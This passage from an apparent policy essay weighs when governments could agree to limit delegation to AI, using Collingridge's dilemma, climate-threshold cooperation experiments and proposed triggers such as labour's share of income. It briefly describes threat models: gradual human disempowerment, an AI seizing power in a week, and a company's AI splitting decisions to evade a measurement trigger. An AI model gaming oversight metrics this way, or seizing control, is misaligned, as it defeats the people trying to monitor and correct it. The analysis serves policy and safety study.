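| Can anyone enforce the agreement? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The agreement becomes worth having in period five, just after it has stopped being possible. Any of three changes would open a window:

- If the countries had the same evidence one period earlier, agreeing would gain them 2 in period three and 7 in period four.
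- If the agreement cost a quarter less, it would gain them 1.25 in period four. Any cost below 8 in that period would be enough.
- If they could still enforce the agreement in period five, it would gain them 2.

Earlier evidence helps most, because the countries can then act while acting is cheap.

Refusing to agree in period four may be reasonable. An estimate of 8 might mean that the agreement has an even chance of preventing a loss of 16 and would otherwise prevent nothing, and that the countries will find out which in period five. Giving up 9 for that is not worthwhile, although half the time they will regret refusing. But they should be willing to give up as much as 1 to keep enforcement possible for another period, since this gives them an even chance of gaining 2. Research that settled the question in period four would be worth 3.5, because it would give them an even chance of gaining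 7.

So a government could reasonably hold off on limiting AI while still paying to keep human auditors, usable records and staff who know how to do the work. Collingridge recommended similar precautions. Genus and Stirling list keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerate error and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. They add that many small units leave more options than a few very large ones.

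Politics can make the estimates too low. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody knows how many fish it is safe to catch, people who profit from fishing press for an optimistic estimate, and the fleet takes too many. If companies that profit from delegation persuaded a government that the expected loss in period four was 5, earlier evidence would have to overcome their lobbying as well as ignorance.

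The article is still fairly optimistic about Collingridge's dilemma. Industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks, often late but well enough. They began cleaning up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, and regulators could do so because the chemistry of exhaust was familiar even though the engines were new. In nuclear power and air travel, where serious failures are rare and hard to predict, they have also managed the risks well by building in several layers of protection at sites run by competent organisations.

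According to the article, risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people and institutions respond to a technology, or when the technology is a diffuse and poorly defined capability. Delegation to AI fits both descriptions. Catching up late also works only if the damage does not suddenly become irreversible, as it does at the end of all three stories.

Reaching an agreement also takes time. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit ozone-depleting gases in 1987, 13 years after chemists warned that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. In a 2024 estimate quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI after AGI arrives and die out as a result, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. If an AI agreement also took 13 years, starting at the end of 2026, it would be signed in 2039.

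Most firms have reported only small gains from AI so far, which suggests that the world is still in one of the early periods, when the parties to an agreement would give up little.

### Whether groups avoid a danger they cannot locate

Economists and biologists have tested how well groups cooperate to avoid a shared catastrophe. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of 30 six-person groups €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it didn't, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

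Five of the ten groups facing a 90% chance reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none of ten at 10%. A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. If nobody paid, players would have kept an average of €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The groups facing the lowest risk were therefore right not to pay, but half of those facing the highest risk lost money by failing to cooperate.

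In these games everyone knew how much was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, made that amount uncertain in an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Players first made non-binding pledges and then chose how many chips to buy.

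When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups succeeded. In each of the two that failed, one player was pivotal in causing the loss by buying far fewer chips than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, since all ten groups succeeded when it could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, no group bought enough to be sure of avoiding the loss, and the average group bought only 77.

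Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how uncertain the threshold was. Their results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results and seem to come from the same groups, so they do not independently confirm them.

| Chips the group needed | What one more €1 chip was worth to its buyer | Groups that made themselves safe |
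|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completed the 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The middle column shows why cooperation collapsed. If the threshold could be any of 100 numbers, each extra chip within that range reduces the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. Nobody interested only in their own money would pay €1 for that, although the chip is worth €2 to the group. The game changes from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma when the range is wider than about 16 chips, and cooperation broke down at roughly that point in the laboratory.

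In a third set of games, described in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), some groups faced no threshold. Each chip still paid everyone €0.05, and a group would have done best to buy 100, but the average group bought 49. Groups that knew a catastrophe lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips bought more, but not enough to be safe. Only 18% of these players bought as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 33% of players who faced no threshold and 98% of those who knew exactly where the threshold was.

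### Warnings that arrive halfway through

Real governments might learn more about a threshold as they approach it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this with 40 groups of six playing a version of Milinski's game. The target was either $120 or a random amount between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

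Nine of ten groups that knew the target paid at least $120, but only three of ten did when it was uncertain. Four of ten did after a vague warning that the target lay between $84 and $156, and seven of ten did after a more precise warning that it lay between $108 and $132, though with so few groups this last improvement could be due to chance. Payments rose sharply after the precise warning, but only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, even though this was just $22 per member.

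Warnings helped less when they showed that groups needed to contribute more than they had expected. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 150 groups of five online. Some groups started out expecting to need about 100 tokens and learned halfway through that they would need about 150. They contributed much more after the warning, but only 28% of groups with a moderately precise warning and 36% with a very precise one reached 150. By halfway, a typical group had contributed about 60 tokens and could add at most 100 more, so nearly everyone would have had to contribute the maximum in every remaining round.

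Groups that knew from the start how many tokens they needed for safety still sometimes failed when the number was high. All of them reached the target when it was 100 tokens, half of everything they had, but only 64% did when it was 150.

### Stories with no visible threshold

In a gradual failure story, people either face harm that builds up steadily or approach a point of no return that they cannot see. Groups in laboratory experiments did badly in both situations. The results also suggest that governments could cooperate without agreeing on exactly how bad losing human control would be, as long as they agreed that it would be very bad and knew roughly where it would begin. Much of the public argument about AI concerns how bad the outcome would be, but settling that might help less than finding out how much delegation is too much.

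The experiments used small groups of strangers, many of them students, playing for sums they could easily afford to lose. The players could not inspect one another, fine a cheat or sign a binding contract. Governments can do all these things, so they may cooperate better than the experiments suggest. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game where each country wanted to join if the others did.

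The experiments are too optimistic in other ways. Every player knew that the catastrophe was real and would cost everyone the same, and nobody had a financial reason to deny it. Players who held back in the early rounds could still contribute in the later ones, whereas people in a gradual failure story slowly lose the power to act. Hurlstone and colleagues also warn that choosing numbers that match the real climate problem is extremely difficult, and nobody has tried to choose them for AI. The experiments are more useful for showing that uncertainty about a threshold makes cooperation harder than for estimating how often governments would fail.

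### Whether a slow failure leaves more chances

A reply to Critch's production web argued that this kind of catastrophe would require governments to keep failing to coordinate for years, despite having opportunities and good reasons to shut the companies down, whereas an AI system seizing power in a week would require only one serious human mistake. The commenter could think of no exact precedent for that much stupidity, but thought the response to covid and the approach of the Second World War came close.

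If governments had a constant 10% chance of reaching an agreement each year, they would have a 41% chance of doing so within five years and an 88% chance within twenty. But mutual reinforcement would make the yearly chance fall. If the yearly chance started at 10% and fell by a fifth each year, the chance of an agreement would be 29% within five years and 40% within twenty. The extra fifteen years would add 11 percentage points instead of 47.

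Climate change is a closer precedent than those the commenter mentioned. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but more than thirty years later the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere is still rising. Because the problem developed slowly, governments had more chances to act, and they reached many further agreements, but they have not done enough to meet the goals they set. Air pollution is a more encouraging case, because rich countries kept revising their rules until they were adequate.

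The difference may be that people could see and smell the pollution, and that the dirty air did not weaken their ability to vote. A slow failure is easier to stop than a fast one if people can see the harm and keep the power to act on it. In Christiano's story they can't see the harm, and in Kulveit and colleagues' they lose the power to act. In Critch's, the windows for action are shorter because of dependence, which people could see growing if they looked for it.

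### What could trigger an agreement

If nobody can find the real threshold, governments could choose an artificial one and agree to act when they reach it. They could base it on the statistics that Kulveit and colleagues propose for measuring disempowerment, such as the share of major decisions made by AI and labour's share of national income. However, Kulveit and colleagues do not say which levels would be dangerous.

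Labour's share of income has some advantages as a trigger. Governments already publish it, and it has stayed near 60% in the United States for so long that a large fall would stand out. But it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and by some measures the American share had drifted down several percentage points before AI could replace many workers. Setting the trigger at a small fall would therefore give false alarms, but waiting for a larger fall might mean the trigger came too late.

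Suppose the share starts at 60% and falls by half a percentage point in the first year, and each year's fall is 1.5 times the previous year's. Suppose also that the statistics take a year to appear and that negotiating an agreement takes two more years.

| Trigger | When labour's share crosses it | When limits begin | Labour's share by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 10 points, then negotiate | Year 6 | Year 9 | 23% |
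| Fall of 3 points, then negotiate | Year 4 | Year 7 | 44% |
| Fall of 10 points, terms already signed | Year 6 | Year 7 | 44% |
| Fall of 3 points, terms already signed | Year 4 | Year 5 | 53% |

Signing the terms in advance gains as much time here as lowering the trigger from 10 points to 3, without causing more false alarms. Countries may also find it easier to accept limits that will apply only if the danger becomes real, because those that doubt the danger expect the limits never to take effect.

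Labour's share of income could fail to capture the loss of control, just as an automation tax could, if firms keep paying people who approve whatever AI proposes. Rising wages could also reassure people at the wrong time. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise during early automation and then collapse before machines can do everything.

The share of major decisions made by AI is closer to what people are worried about, but somebody has to define a major decision and tell real human approval from approval given without review. Any trigger for expensive limits also becomes a measurable target like those in *What failure looks like*. Companies would have a strong reason to keep the share down, and a company's AI could learn to split one large decision into fifty small ones. Spending that no person has approved may be easier to count, as long as payments go through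 banks that keep records.

*‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024), a paper in Nature Climate Change, argues that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to prompt action effectively, and that talk of them leads people to confuse policy targets with properties of the climate. If governments chose to act once labour's share fell to 50%, people might similarly assume that 51% was safe.

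An artificial target can still help a group coordinate. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which Milinski and others added a target that groups had to reach halfway through the game, which modestly improved their chances of reaching the final target. In a later experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, players' halfway pledges predicted what they would pay, but their first pledges did not. An agreement on AI could require countries to make new commitments whenever an indicator crossed a set level.

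Governments could also directly measure the abilities that people lose in the stories. A water company could try to run for a week without AI. Independent experts could pick a few automated systems at random each year and check whether they can still explain how those systems work. A finance ministry could publish how much of its revenue comes from taxes on people's work. A single government could start all three without waiting for its rivals, because none of these checks would slow its economy much. If the water company failed, the government would find out while it could still hire and train the people it needed.
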